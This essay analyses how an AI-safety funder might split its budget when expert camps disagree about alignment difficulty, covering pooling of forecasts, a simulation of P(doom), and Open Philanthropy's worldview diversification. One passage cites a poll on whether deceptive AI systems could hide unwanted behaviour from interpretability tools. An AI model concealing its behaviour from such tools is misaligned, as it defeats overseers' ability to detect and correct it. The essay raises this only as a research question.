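Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found for testing their disagreement by 2030 would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, on average. This suggests that the two sides interpret much the same evidence differently, which favours a linear pool. Some forecasters answer exactly zero, which makes a geometric pool zero however high the other forecasts are. A commenter on the survey of safety leaders reports that seven people answered zero in a 2022 forecasting tournament when asked about extinction from AI by 2100. Among the rest, the 5th and 95th percentiles were about one in a million and 37%.

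### Two worldviews, or one line from calm to worried?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) claims to find two groups among 111 AI researchers and engineers, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that AI would remain a tool without goals of its own, and that people could always switch it off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the result as evidence of two polarised camps.

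The correlations show that certain beliefs go together, but not that experts fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear just as readily if experts were spread along one line from calm to worried, with most near the middle. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the answers had a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard deviation would be 1.4 if answers were spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if they were split between the two extremes. The experts were therefore not completely polarised, but there could still be a milder division between people answering 2 and people answering 4.

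The mix of respondents also matters. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on that statement and industry staff 3.6, but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. A survey with equal numbers from each profession might look much more divided. A meeting of safety leaders, by contrast, overrepresents people who are worried about AI, because those who expect little danger from it rarely make a career of preventing it. One commenter on the leaders' survey guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject.

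Some surveys come closer to asking about difficulty. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?* reports 2026 polls by a research group, one of which asked whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. If they can, level 6 techniques may fail. In the wider community, 84% agreed. A panel of 14 researchers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. CaML warns that a middle answer could mean either neutrality or uncertainty. The panel leaned heavily towards people who work on animal welfare and extreme suffering. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers don't think the field is on track to solve the problem, but they could believe this either because the problem is hard or because too few people work on it.

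### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. One entry, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, tried to replace the single probability of AI catastrophe, or P(doom), with a distribution. Bates started from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith that breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. He adapted the steps to the fund's question and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

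| Step, given the steps above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
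| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps happen | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Each step's figure is a geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, and the last row is the product of the six figures. Bates argued that these averages hide the disagreement within each step, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. Bates created 5,000 imaginary forecasters, each by picking a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplying the six answers.

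The geometric mean of the odds across these imaginary forecasts was 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The forecasts skew low because each is a product of several answers, and one low answer keeps the product low however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

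Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but that if we don't, the risk is much higher than the average estimate. On this view, funders should plan separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world, rather than for a single world with medium risk. Giving up much of AI's economic benefit might be worthwhile in a high-risk world, while countries in a low-risk world might treat AI more like natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. Bates also wanted much more spending on finding out which world we are in, and thought the best early clue was the probability that alignment turns out to be easy.

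The large gap between the averages depends partly on when the averaging takes place.

| Average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Averaging odds geometrically tends to raise the result for single steps, where most answers are above 50%, and lowers it for the products, most of which are far below 50%. The arithmetic mean is the same in both columns because, for independent draws, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, noticed that the 9.7% could therefore be calculated without a simulation.

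The 1.6% estimate is also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates removed these, including the lowest tenth at each step, it rose to about 7%. Nearly all of the 42 respondents thought the risk was higher than 1.6%, as did all 44 people in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Other commenters objected that the six-step structure leaves out other routes to catastrophe. One multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, using no information about AI, and typically got about 1.5%.

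The larger problem is that the method builds each imaginary forecaster from different people's answers. Suppose half of the respondents said 90% at each of the six steps and the other half said 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers would give two separate groups, one at 53% and the other at one in a million. But only one imaginary forecaster in 64 would draw six answers of 90%, so the simulation would show a large mass of low risk estimates and a thin tail of high ones. That resembles what Bates found. The real respondents were less divided, although low answers did cluster: all the answers below 10% came from ten people, five of whom gave more than one. Bates thought this clustering was too slight to change the conclusion, but we can't tell from the result whether the respondents formed two camps.

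### Forming a belief and betting on it

Commenters mainly disagreed about which average a funder should act on. One accepted that geometric averaging may be a good way to turn several experts' forecasts into a belief. If experts give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, a reasonable belief might centre on 1 to 100, with a wide margin on either side. But the commenter argued that someone betting on that belief should use the arithmetic mean over the whole margin, which is higher than the centre.

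The commenter's example is a game in which the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with both equally likely. A player can press a button that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%. A player who used that figure would expect to lose about $11 on average and would wrongly decline to press the button.

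Another commenter showed that the 1.6% contradicts Bates's own distribution. If there is a 7.6% chance of being in a world where the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total. Bates replied that there may be no principled reason to prefer either average, and that both discard information about the distribution. That is a fair warning against relying on averages, but if the imaginary forecasts describe possible worlds, as Bates's conclusion requires, the overall probability has to be 9.7%. A grant that cut the risk by a tenth would then avert about one percentage point of risk instead of 0.16.

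It is doubtful that the forecasts describe possible worlds. A further comment describes two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss, whatever anyone learns about alignment. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Bates's method would treat them identically, though the second has a two-peaked belief about difficulty. Some of Bates's respondents wanted to give two-peaked answers, but the form accepted only one number per step.

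If three quarters of experts say that a step is almost certain and the rest say it is almost impossible, they may be disagreeing about a fixed fact, such as how hard alignment is. Safety work might then change little whichever group is right. Or they may be predicting whether only well-resourced developers will build the most powerful AI, which policy could influence. This distinction affects what to fund, but the survey answers are the same in both cases.

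### What a better survey would ask

A survey of alignment difficulty would have to separate what a funder can change from what it can't. It could define each level of difficulty by the technique that would be enough to solve alignment, as Martin's scale does, and ask experts to divide 100 points among the levels. The survey would also need to specify which systems the technique must work for. A second question could ask for the chance of catastrophe at each level, given the effort each expert expects. Multiplying an expert's two answers for each level and adding the results would give their P(doom), which provides a check on consistency.

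Hubinger has already done something similar informally. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he uses Olah's spectrum to describe his view, putting substantial probability on alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme and expressing some scepticism that it is as hard as P versus NP. He also gives separate probabilities for different technical causes of failure. His probability that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned system fell from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5% in late 2025. A single P(doom) would not have shown which part of his view had changed.

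The survey could also ask what experts expect to see next. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find forecasting questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk, and produced 75 questions. A funder could use the answers to similar questions about alignment difficulty to adjust how much weight it gives each camp.

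To choose among the three programmes with a linear pool, a funder needs only each expert's probabilities that difficulty is below 4, between 4 and 6, and above 6. Counting the peaks or using a geometric pool would require probabilities for narrower ranges of difficulty. Those finer answers might also make the choice of pool less important. For example, if every expert turned out to hold the same two-peaked belief, both pools would keep both peaks.

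## Why does Coefficient Giving split its money between worldviews, and do its reasons cover a dispute about facts?

A funder could give each camp of experts its own budget instead of averaging their beliefs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has done something similar for about a decade by dividing its money between worldviews. The reason it finds most compelling is that people with different values may have no common measure of success. That reason doesn't apply to camps A and B, because both want to avoid an AI catastrophe and so share a measure. Coefficient Giving's other reasons do apply, but they are mostly reasons to fund several programmes, which a funder can also do with a single pooled distribution.

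### Ten times the money for twice the good

*Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky, defines a worldview as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. He includes beliefs about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. A single worldview usually mixes all three.

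The choice of worldview can greatly change how valuable a grant appears. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, so $100 buys 10,000. Someone who values people 100 times as much as hens would still conclude that the campaigns did 100 times as much good as the charity, while anyone who gives hens no moral weight would conclude that they did none. Karnofsky considers it unlikely that the true ratio of human to hen value falls in the narrow range where the two options are about equally good.

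This seems to favour putting all the money behind the best worldview, and Karnofsky takes that argument seriously. An investor diversifies partly to avoid ruin, but a foundation suffers no special penalty for achieving nothing, so Open Philanthropy aimed to maximise the expected good it did. Karnofsky's case for splitting therefore starts from diminishing returns rather than caution. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities. Beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

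Suppose a funder can afford to give each of ten worldviews the amount at which this rule of thumb starts to apply. That amount achieves 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Open Philanthropy calculates in a note to the article that giving all the money to the best worldview would double its 5 units to 10, while an even split would achieve 5 + 9 = 14.

An uneven split would do better still. If the rule of thumb holds at every scale, the good achieved is proportional to spending^0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The last dollar given to each worldview then achieves the same amount of good when the best worldview has ten times as much money as each of the others.

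| Share for the best worldview | Good from the best | Good from the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 53% | 8.24 | 7.42 | 15.66 |

An even split loses its advantage if one worldview is good enough. If the first portion of money achieves v units in the best worldview, concentrating the money there achieves 2v and splitting it evenly achieves v + 9, so concentrating achieves more when v exceeds 9. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value. The hen example shows that this condition is demanding, since the two kinds of giving could easily differ by a factor of 100.

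Splitting money between worldviews is more attractive when estimates of their value may be wrong. In another note, Open Philanthropy supposes that one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even split always funds the 1,000-unit worldview, so it achieves at least 1,008 units. A funder who puts everything behind the apparent best has a one in ten chance of picking that worldview, and can expect about 208 units.

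Karnofsky's second argument treats worldviews as people with different values. Ten people, for example, might each care about a different cause and not yet know which of them will become rich. They could agree that the rich one will share the money among all ten causes. By the rule of thumb, the rich person's favourite cause would then get 1 unit of good instead of 2, but everyone else's would get 1 instead of none. Before anyone knows who will be rich, behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, each person expects their cause to get 1 unit with the agreement and 0.2 without it. Karnofsky thinks a large funder should act as if bound by such an agreement.

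Splitting the money also has practical benefits. Staff who already know a cause can expand its funding quickly if the organisation changes its mind, which is a form of option value. They can also apply lessons from one cause to another and advise donors with different priorities. Backing ten long shots rather than one gives a funder a better chance of learning whether its judgement was good, because it can see how many succeed. These benefits depend on having a large budget. Karnofsky doesn't recommend worldview diversification to someone who gives $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

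### Buckets and bargains

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy described how it might use these ideas to set budgets. It contrasted a "default approach", which scores every grant on one scale and funds the best, with dividing the money into buckets that each have their own goals and standards. The main buckets would follow three worldviews. A long-termist bucket would judge grants by how much they improved civilisation's long-run prospects. The other two would aim for nearer-term benefits, one for people alone and one for people and animals.

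One objection to the default approach was that its answer can depend on the unit of measurement. A funder might think it equally likely that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and that it matters a billionth as much. Measured in human lives, a chicken's expected value is about 0.5% of a person's, so one person is worth about 200 chickens. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth either 100 chickens or a billion, which averages to about 500 million. The choice of unit therefore determines whether the same beliefs favour chickens or people. Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it. It suggested that the two views might be incommensurable, meaning that there is no exchange rate between the things they value.

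Open Philanthropy's "outlier opportunities" principle also supported splitting the money. Suppose campaigns for hens do the equivalent of 5 years of good for people per dollar, and GiveWell's charities do one year of good per $500. A funder finds a treatment for a rare disease that would do 2 million years of good for $1 million, or 2 years per dollar. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as the usual human-focused grant but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a funder following the default approach of maximizing good per dollar would reject it. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

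Splitting the money equally between buckets would solve these problems, but Open Philanthropy called that a "blunt and unprincipled approach" to uncertainty. It wanted to give more to worldviews it found more plausible, and to those with more value at stake. Suppose it had 80% confidence in one worldview and 20% in a second, whose grants would do 1,000 times as much good if it were right. Expected value would favour the second by 250 to 1. Open Philanthropy planned a compromise that would increase the second worldview's share without giving it nearly everything.

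A funder could also set budgets by imagining deals between spokespeople for the worldviews. A long-termist and a near-termist might agree to move money to long-term causes if the risk of civilisation's collapse turned out to be above some level, and to near-term causes if it turned out to be below another. Open Philanthropy used the term "fairness agreement" for a deal that the two would have made earlier, when they knew less, and that a funder now honours. Under such an agreement, a worldview would get more money if its opportunities had turned out surprisingly good, and might also get more if other philanthropists neglected it.

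Open Philanthropy expected to put at least half of its money into long-termist buckets, which included work on AI risk. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", probably through GiveWell's recommendations. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on scientific research and policy work, mainly for practical reasons, and a substantial but undecided amount on farm animals. The funders of Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, would make the final decision.

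### The policy in late 2026

The current statement of the policy is Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which describes four worldviews.

| Worldview | What it prioritises |
|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing | measurable gains in wellbeing, often for some of the world's poorest people |
| Global Catastrophic Risk | preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm |
| Scientific and Technological Progress | improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another |
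| Animal-Inclusive | the welfare of animals as well as people |

Science was once a practical bucket and is now a worldview of its own. The main argument for splitting has also changed. Karnofsky began with expected value and doubted how much sense it made to compare good across moral views. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurable values the most compelling reason to split, and treats diminishing returns, option value and learning as further support. It concedes that incommensurability is "a controversial philosophical stance", and that dividing money this way will not maximise impact by any single standard. It generally sets shares by how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula.

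The sums outside AI are large. Reid (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, published on 30 November 2026. With the $1 billion already promised for 2026, that makes $4.5 billion over three years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's top charities $75 million for 2017. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes combined in 2025.

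Those commitments also show how separate standards work in practice. Reid attributes the increase to Good Ventures' wish to spend faster, the expected arrival of other donors, and the time charities need to expand. Programmes in the main malaria partnership must meet GiveWell's cost-effectiveness standard, and Reid doesn't compare them with grants for AI safety or animals.

### Budgets that leave gains for both sides

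Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can leave every worldview worse off. Suppose a funder gives animal welfare and global health fixed annual budgets. In the first year, another $1 million would buy 10 units of progress for animals or 2 for health. In the second year, it would buy 5 units for animals or 3 for health. The funder could move $1 million from health to animals in the first year and back in the second. Animals would gain 10 units and lose 5, while health would lose 2 and gain 3.

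Even if the benefits of the two causes can't be compared, the funder should still make this trade, because each cause gains in its own units. Allowing deals between buckets, as Open Philanthropy proposed in 2018, would solve the problem. Sempere accepts that it could, but objects that the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things like the negotiators' skill or stubbornness. A funder might satisfy its own preferences better by estimating how much it values progress in each cause and then maximising the total. Sempere admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes, but thinks better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

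Coefficient Giving rejects a common currency for moral worldviews. One person may prize bonds between people alive today, while another adds up welfare across all sentient beings. They disagree about what kind of thing matters, and more research might not settle that. Sempere's example is a strong argument against budgets that never change, but it doesn't show that a common currency exists.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, try to give the practice a firmer basis. They find it intuitive that someone torn between two moral theories should divide donations in proportion to their confidence in each, but point out that the usual theory doesn't support this. In their example, Jane has 60% confidence in a theory that rates deworming pills five times as highly as soup kitchens, and 40% in one that reverses the ratio. If she spends d% of her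 money on deworming, the expected moral value is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

This is highest when d is 100, so she should give everything to deworming. Maximizing expected value would lead to a proportional split only by coincidence, for example if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. The logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model of problem difficulty do diminish at that rate when the stakes are equal.

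Proportional splitting also fails when the grants work against each other. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. Spending it all on bed nets against malaria would be better under both theories, although it isn't the best option under either.

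Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat each theory as the owner of a share of the money, free to spend it alone or make a deal. To choose among deals, they use a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It multiplies the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal, and picks the deal with the largest product. Gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 is 16 and 2 × 6 is only 12. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten would make every product ten times larger, so the same deal would win. This means the method needs no exchange rate between the theories' values, and a theory can't take over the budget because its values are expressed in enormous numbers.

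Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several other methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person believes possible. One of these methods is variance normalisation, which rescales the theories so that their values are equally spread out. Open Philanthropy listed it in 2018 as a possible way to work out fairness agreements.

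### Camps that want the same thing

Open Philanthropy's worldviews mix moral and factual positions, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call its rationale for splitting money between them "somewhat imprecise". But in its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy asked how far to model worldviews as agents with fundamentally different goals, who can trade, and how far to model them as empirical beliefs, which a funder can assign probabilities to and handle by expected value. Beliefs about alignment difficulty fit the second description.

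According to a footnote in the update, people might give animals no moral weight because they think humans have special obligations to one another, or because they think animals aren't conscious. Open Philanthropy saw no evidence that could justify high confidence that animals aren't conscious, and said the default approach would be appropriate for uncertainty about that question. Its reasoning therefore implies using one set of probabilities for a purely factual dispute, even one as contested as whether animals are conscious.

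The problem with units doesn't arise for camps A and B either. Suppose a grant for the easy-world programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if camp A is right, and does nothing if camp B is right. If the two camps get equal weight, the grant lowers the chance by half a point. A percentage point of risk means the same thing whichever camp is right, so changing the unit can't reverse the answer. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the general point with a casino, where a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. Moral theories may have no such common unit.

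If a veil of ignorance hid which camp would control the money, the members of camps A and B might well agree to share it, but only because each camp is confident that the other is wrong and would waste it. If the veil also hid which camp they belonged to, they would want whatever reduced risk most, given an equal chance that each camp was right. This is equivalent to using a linear pool with equal weights. Karnofsky's argument assumed that people's values would stay different however much they learned, whereas evidence could at least in principle show that one camp is wrong about alignment.

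Funders don't need separate budgets to take outlier opportunities in a dispute like this. The rare-disease treatment lost because the other side's ordinary grants were 2,500 times as good as the ordinary grants on its own side. If each camp's usual grants would achieve similar amounts when that camp is right, a funder using the pooled beliefs would still choose an exceptional grant. Even if camp B's weight were only 1%, a grant that would achieve 1,000 times the usual amount if camp B is right would have about ten times the expected value of camp A's usual grants.

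The remaining reasons all apply to a dispute about facts. If each programme's returns diminish, a funder should support both the easy-world and hard-world programmes. It may also be worth paying a few theorists for many years even if camp B has little weight, because nobody could quickly assemble such a team after new evidence arrived. Work on each programme could also produce lessons for the others. But a funder can count all of these benefits when it calculates a portfolio's expected value, so none of them requires camp B to have its own budget. For example, the chance that the funder will later need theorists depends on how probable it thinks camp B's view is and how soon evidence might arrive.

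A funder should be careful not to split its money merely to be sure of having helped. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that caution about one's own impact can conflict with benevolence. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Suppose also that two portfolios cost the same.

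| Portfolio | Risk in an easy world | Risk in a hard world | Reduction in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | none |
| Hedged | 10% | 20% | 10 points and 10 points |
| Aimed at hard worlds | 19% | 9% | 1 point and 21 points |

The portfolio aimed at hard worlds leaves an equal chance of a 9% or 19% risk, which is plainly better than the hedged portfolio's equal chance of 10% or 20%. A funder who wanted to be sure of making a large difference would still choose the hedged portfolio. Greaves and colleagues also find that when many people give this cautiously, the combined result can be worse by everyone's standards. Karnofsky's stated aim of maximising expected good avoids this mistake. Wanting to be sure of making a large difference is no better a reason to split money when the dispute is about facts.

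Open Philanthropy's main divisions also group both camps together. Work on AI risk belonged to the long-termist buckets in 2018 and now fits the Global Catastrophic Risk worldview. Within each bucket, Open Philanthropy planned to choose the grants that best served the bucket's goal. The update allowed for narrower buckets, such as one for reducing pandemic risk, but it defined its examples by their aims, not by a forecast that only some experts accept.

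Camps can also disagree about values. Some people who expect alignment to be very hard want to pause AI development, which would delay any medical and economic benefits from AI. How much of that benefit to give up for a lower risk of extinction is partly a moral question, so learning how hard alignment is wouldn't answer it. Coefficient Giving's main argument for splitting its money might apply to this kind of disagreement.

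### When the camps disagree about evidence

The best argument for treating the camps as worldviews is that they may disagree about what counts as evidence. Leike and Hubinger already differ over how much to trust the success of simple remedies as a guide to harder problems. In a more extreme version, one camp would trust only experiments and regard arguments about future systems as speculation, while the other would rely on theory and consider experiments on today's systems almost irrelevant. The two camps could then read all the same papers and never agree on how much to change their minds.

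Open Philanthropy described a similar difficulty in 2018. Some people favour near-term causes because they distrust speculation about the distant future, even when it is weighted by a modest probability. The default approach assigns this distrust a probability and puts it into the same kind of calculation that the sceptics distrust. Open Philanthropy called that "question-begging", and described worldviews as practically incommensurable when no reasonable method of comparing them is fair to both. A pooled distribution could be unfair to a camp of experimenters in the same way, because it would treat theorists' figures and experimental results as the same kind of input, which is what the experimenters object to.

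This argument has some force, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. In the 2018 examples, even a low probability of being right gave the speculative side most of the money, because its calculation included billions of animals or a vast number of future people. Neither alignment camp has such an advantage. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the easy-world and hard-world programmes equal chances. A sceptic who thinks camp B's methods are poor can argue for lowering its weight, which would reduce the hard-world programme's share. By contrast, lowering the probability of long-termism from 50% to 5% would hardly matter if the stakes were a trillion times larger.

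Hubinger and many safety leaders have also given numerical probabilities themselves, so they can't easily object when a funder turns their views into probabilities. An expert who refuses to give any figure because nobody has a reliable way to produce one could make that objection more easily.

A dispute about methods can be partly about facts. In 2018 Open Philanthropy was studying whether long-range speculation had as bad a record as people believed. A funder could likewise ask how often theoretical arguments about AI had predicted problems before experiments found them, and how often people had drawn wrong conclusions about larger systems from experiments on small ones. The answers wouldn't settle how hard alignment is, but they would be relevant to both camps' claims about method, and the funder could use them to adjust the weight it gives each camp.

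A funder that gives each camp a separate budget still has to judge between the camps. If no fair standard can show how much weight camp B deserves in a pool, none can show how large its budget should be either. Equal budgets are just as arbitrary as equal weights, and experimenters who think theory is worthless will object as much to giving theorists half the money as to giving them half the weight. The funder's purpose is to reduce risk and neither camp has a claim to the money, so the fairness of the procedure is a weak reason to split it equally.

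With separate budgets, a funder doesn't have to express every argument for a grant as a probability. A theorist could use mathematicians' standards to fund a promising proof, and an experimenter could use engineers' standards to fund a new test. Under a pooled allocation, the funder has to estimate how likely each project is to succeed and how much it would then reduce risk, and these estimates could be little better than guesses. Karnofsky considered a compromise in which a funder unsure whether two worldviews are commensurable gives some weight to the allocation that would suit each possibility. Similarly, a funder unsure whether the camps disagree about facts or about standards of evidence could allocate part of its budget by pooling their beliefs and let the camps spend the rest.

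Delegating grants to specialists brings much of the same benefit. Open Philanthropy found in 2018 that a stable budget for each cause helped its specialists plan, and that comparing every grant across causes was impractical because no one person knew enough about all the causes. A safety funder could use the pooled distribution to set budgets for the three programmes, let specialists choose the grants, and review the budgets when new evidence arrived. That would use the specialists' knowledge without assigning the money by belief, since a mathematician can choose theory grants well without sharing camp B's view that alignment is hard.

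## How does the portfolio change if each camp gets its own budget?

In the running example, giving camps A and B equal budgets produces nearly the same portfolio as a linear pool if money can do as much good in easy worlds as in hard ones. In that case, the choice between a linear and a geometric average matters far more than whether the budget is split. Splitting the budget clearly changes the linear pool's portfolio when money would achieve much more in one camp's world than in the other's. Separate budgets also create problems, such as deciding who pays for work that both camps find moderately useful.

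Suppose the funder has $100 million. Under a pooled allocation, it averages the camps' beliefs and chooses the split that is best according to that average. Under separate budgets, each camp gets $50 million and divides it according to its own beliefs. We assume for now that neither camp considers what the other will do. As before, a programme does good only if the difficulty turns out to be in its range.

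### How quickly returns diminish

With logarithmic returns, the proportional heuristic gives the best split, so under the linear pool the easy-world programme gets 42% of the budget, the middle one 16% and the hard-world one 42%. Separate budgets give the same split. If camp A has weight w, it controls that share of the budget and camp B controls the rest. When the camps assign probabilities a and b to the world a programme targets, camp A spends w·a of the total budget on that programme and camp B spends (1 − w)·b. The sum is the linear pool's probability, so the two methods agree for any weights.

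Under Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb that ten times the money does twice the good, the good done is proportional to m^0.301, where m is the money spent. If a programme pays off with probability p, the expected value of one more dollar is proportional to p·m^(−0.699). The funder should move money until this is equal for every programme, which happens when each programme's money is proportional to

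p^(1/0.699) = p^1.43.

Under this rule, a programme that is twice as likely to work gets 2.7 times as much money, so the most likely programme gets a larger share than it would under a proportional split. Camp A would spend $45.8 million of its $50 million on the easy-world programme, $4.2 million on the middle one and less than $5,000 on the hard-world one. Camp B would do the reverse.

| Returns | Linear pool (easy/middle/hard) | Separate budgets | Geometric pool |
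|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 42/16/42 | 42/16/42 | 16/68/16 |
| Tenfold money, double the good | 45/11/45 | 46/8/46 | 10/80/10 |
| Constant | easy and hard tie | 50/0/50 | 0/100/0 |

Some rows don't sum to 100 because of rounding. In the second row, separate budgets give the middle programme slightly less than the linear pool does, because each camp is more confident about its favourite than the pool is about any programme. Under the linear pool's beliefs, this reduces the expected good by less than 0.1%, whereas the geometric pool's split would reduce it by 23%. If the geometric pool's beliefs were right instead, the linear pool's split would reduce it by 25%. For a funder with two equal camps, how to average their beliefs therefore matters much more than whether to let them spend separately.

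With constant returns, a funder using the linear pool backs only the best programme. At equal weights, the easy-world and hard-world programmes tie, so the funder could divide the money between them in any way, including the 50/0/50 split that separate budgets produce. Any difference in the weights breaks the tie. If camp A's weight were 51%, the whole $100 million would go to the easy-world programme under the linear pool, while $49 million would still go to the hard-world programme under separate budgets.

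When returns diminish slowly, separate budgets lose more value if the camps have unequal weights. If camp A has 80% of the weight and returns are constant, separate budgets achieve 15% less than the pooled allocation. Under the rule of thumb, the pooled split is 79/10/11 and the separate one is 73/8/18, but the loss is only about 0.5%.

### When money does less in hard worlds

The same sum may reduce risk more in some of the three difficulty ranges than in others. If alignment is hard and people need a basic theory, work on that theory might be so slow that a given sum reduces risk by only a tenth as much as it would in an easier world. Both camps could agree about this and still disagree about how hard alignment is.

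Under the rule of thumb, the linear pool then gives 78/19/3, while separate budgets give 46/40/14. Camp A hardly changes its plans, because it never expected to need the theory. Camp B moves 71% of its money to the middle programme. It thinks difficulty is about five times as likely to be above 6 as between 4 and 6, but money spent on the middle programme would do ten times as much good if it succeeds. Camp B moves none to the easy-world programme, because it is almost sure alignment isn't easy.

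Separate budgets now achieve 5% less than the pooled allocation when judged by the linear pool's beliefs, about the same as losing 16% of the budget. The two splits also no longer match exactly under logarithmic returns, with the pooled split becoming 68/25/7 and the separate one 42/40/17. Unlike equal budgets, the linear pool takes account of how much good money can do if each camp is right.

The funder could correct most of this by cutting camp B's budget. With $10 million for camp B and $90 million for camp A, the split under the rule of thumb is about 83/15/3. But to choose the right cut, the funder has to estimate what money achieves in each range and how likely each range is, and it would need the same estimates for a pooled allocation.

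### Leaving the middle programme to the other camp

Camps that know about each other's plans may spend less on programmes they both value. Suppose again that money does equal good in all three ranges. Each camp wants the middle programme to have about 9% as much money as its own favourite. If camp A ignores camp B, it contributes $4.2 million to the middle programme. But if it expects camp B to contribute that much, it has little reason to add more, and camp B reasons the same way.

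They reach a stable outcome when neither camp wants to change its spending, given what the other spends. The easy-world and hard-world programmes then have equal sums, and the middle one has 9.1% of either sum. If x is the money for each outer programme, in millions,

x + x + 0.091x = 100,

so x is about 47.8 and the middle programme gets only $4.3 million. That is about half its share when the camps ignore each other, and well under half of the 11% that it gets from the linear pool. The effect is the familiar problem of free-riding, in which people leave others to pay for something that benefits all of them.

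The loss here is only 0.7% of the expected good, because both camps consider the middle programme unlikely to pay off. It would be larger for something both camps valued highly, such as training researchers who could work on any of the three programmes. A funder who controls the whole budget can fix this by spending $11 million on the middle programme first and dividing the rest equally between the camps. Each camp would then think the middle programme had enough money and would put nearly all of its share into its favourite, which reproduces the linear pool's 45/11/45 split.

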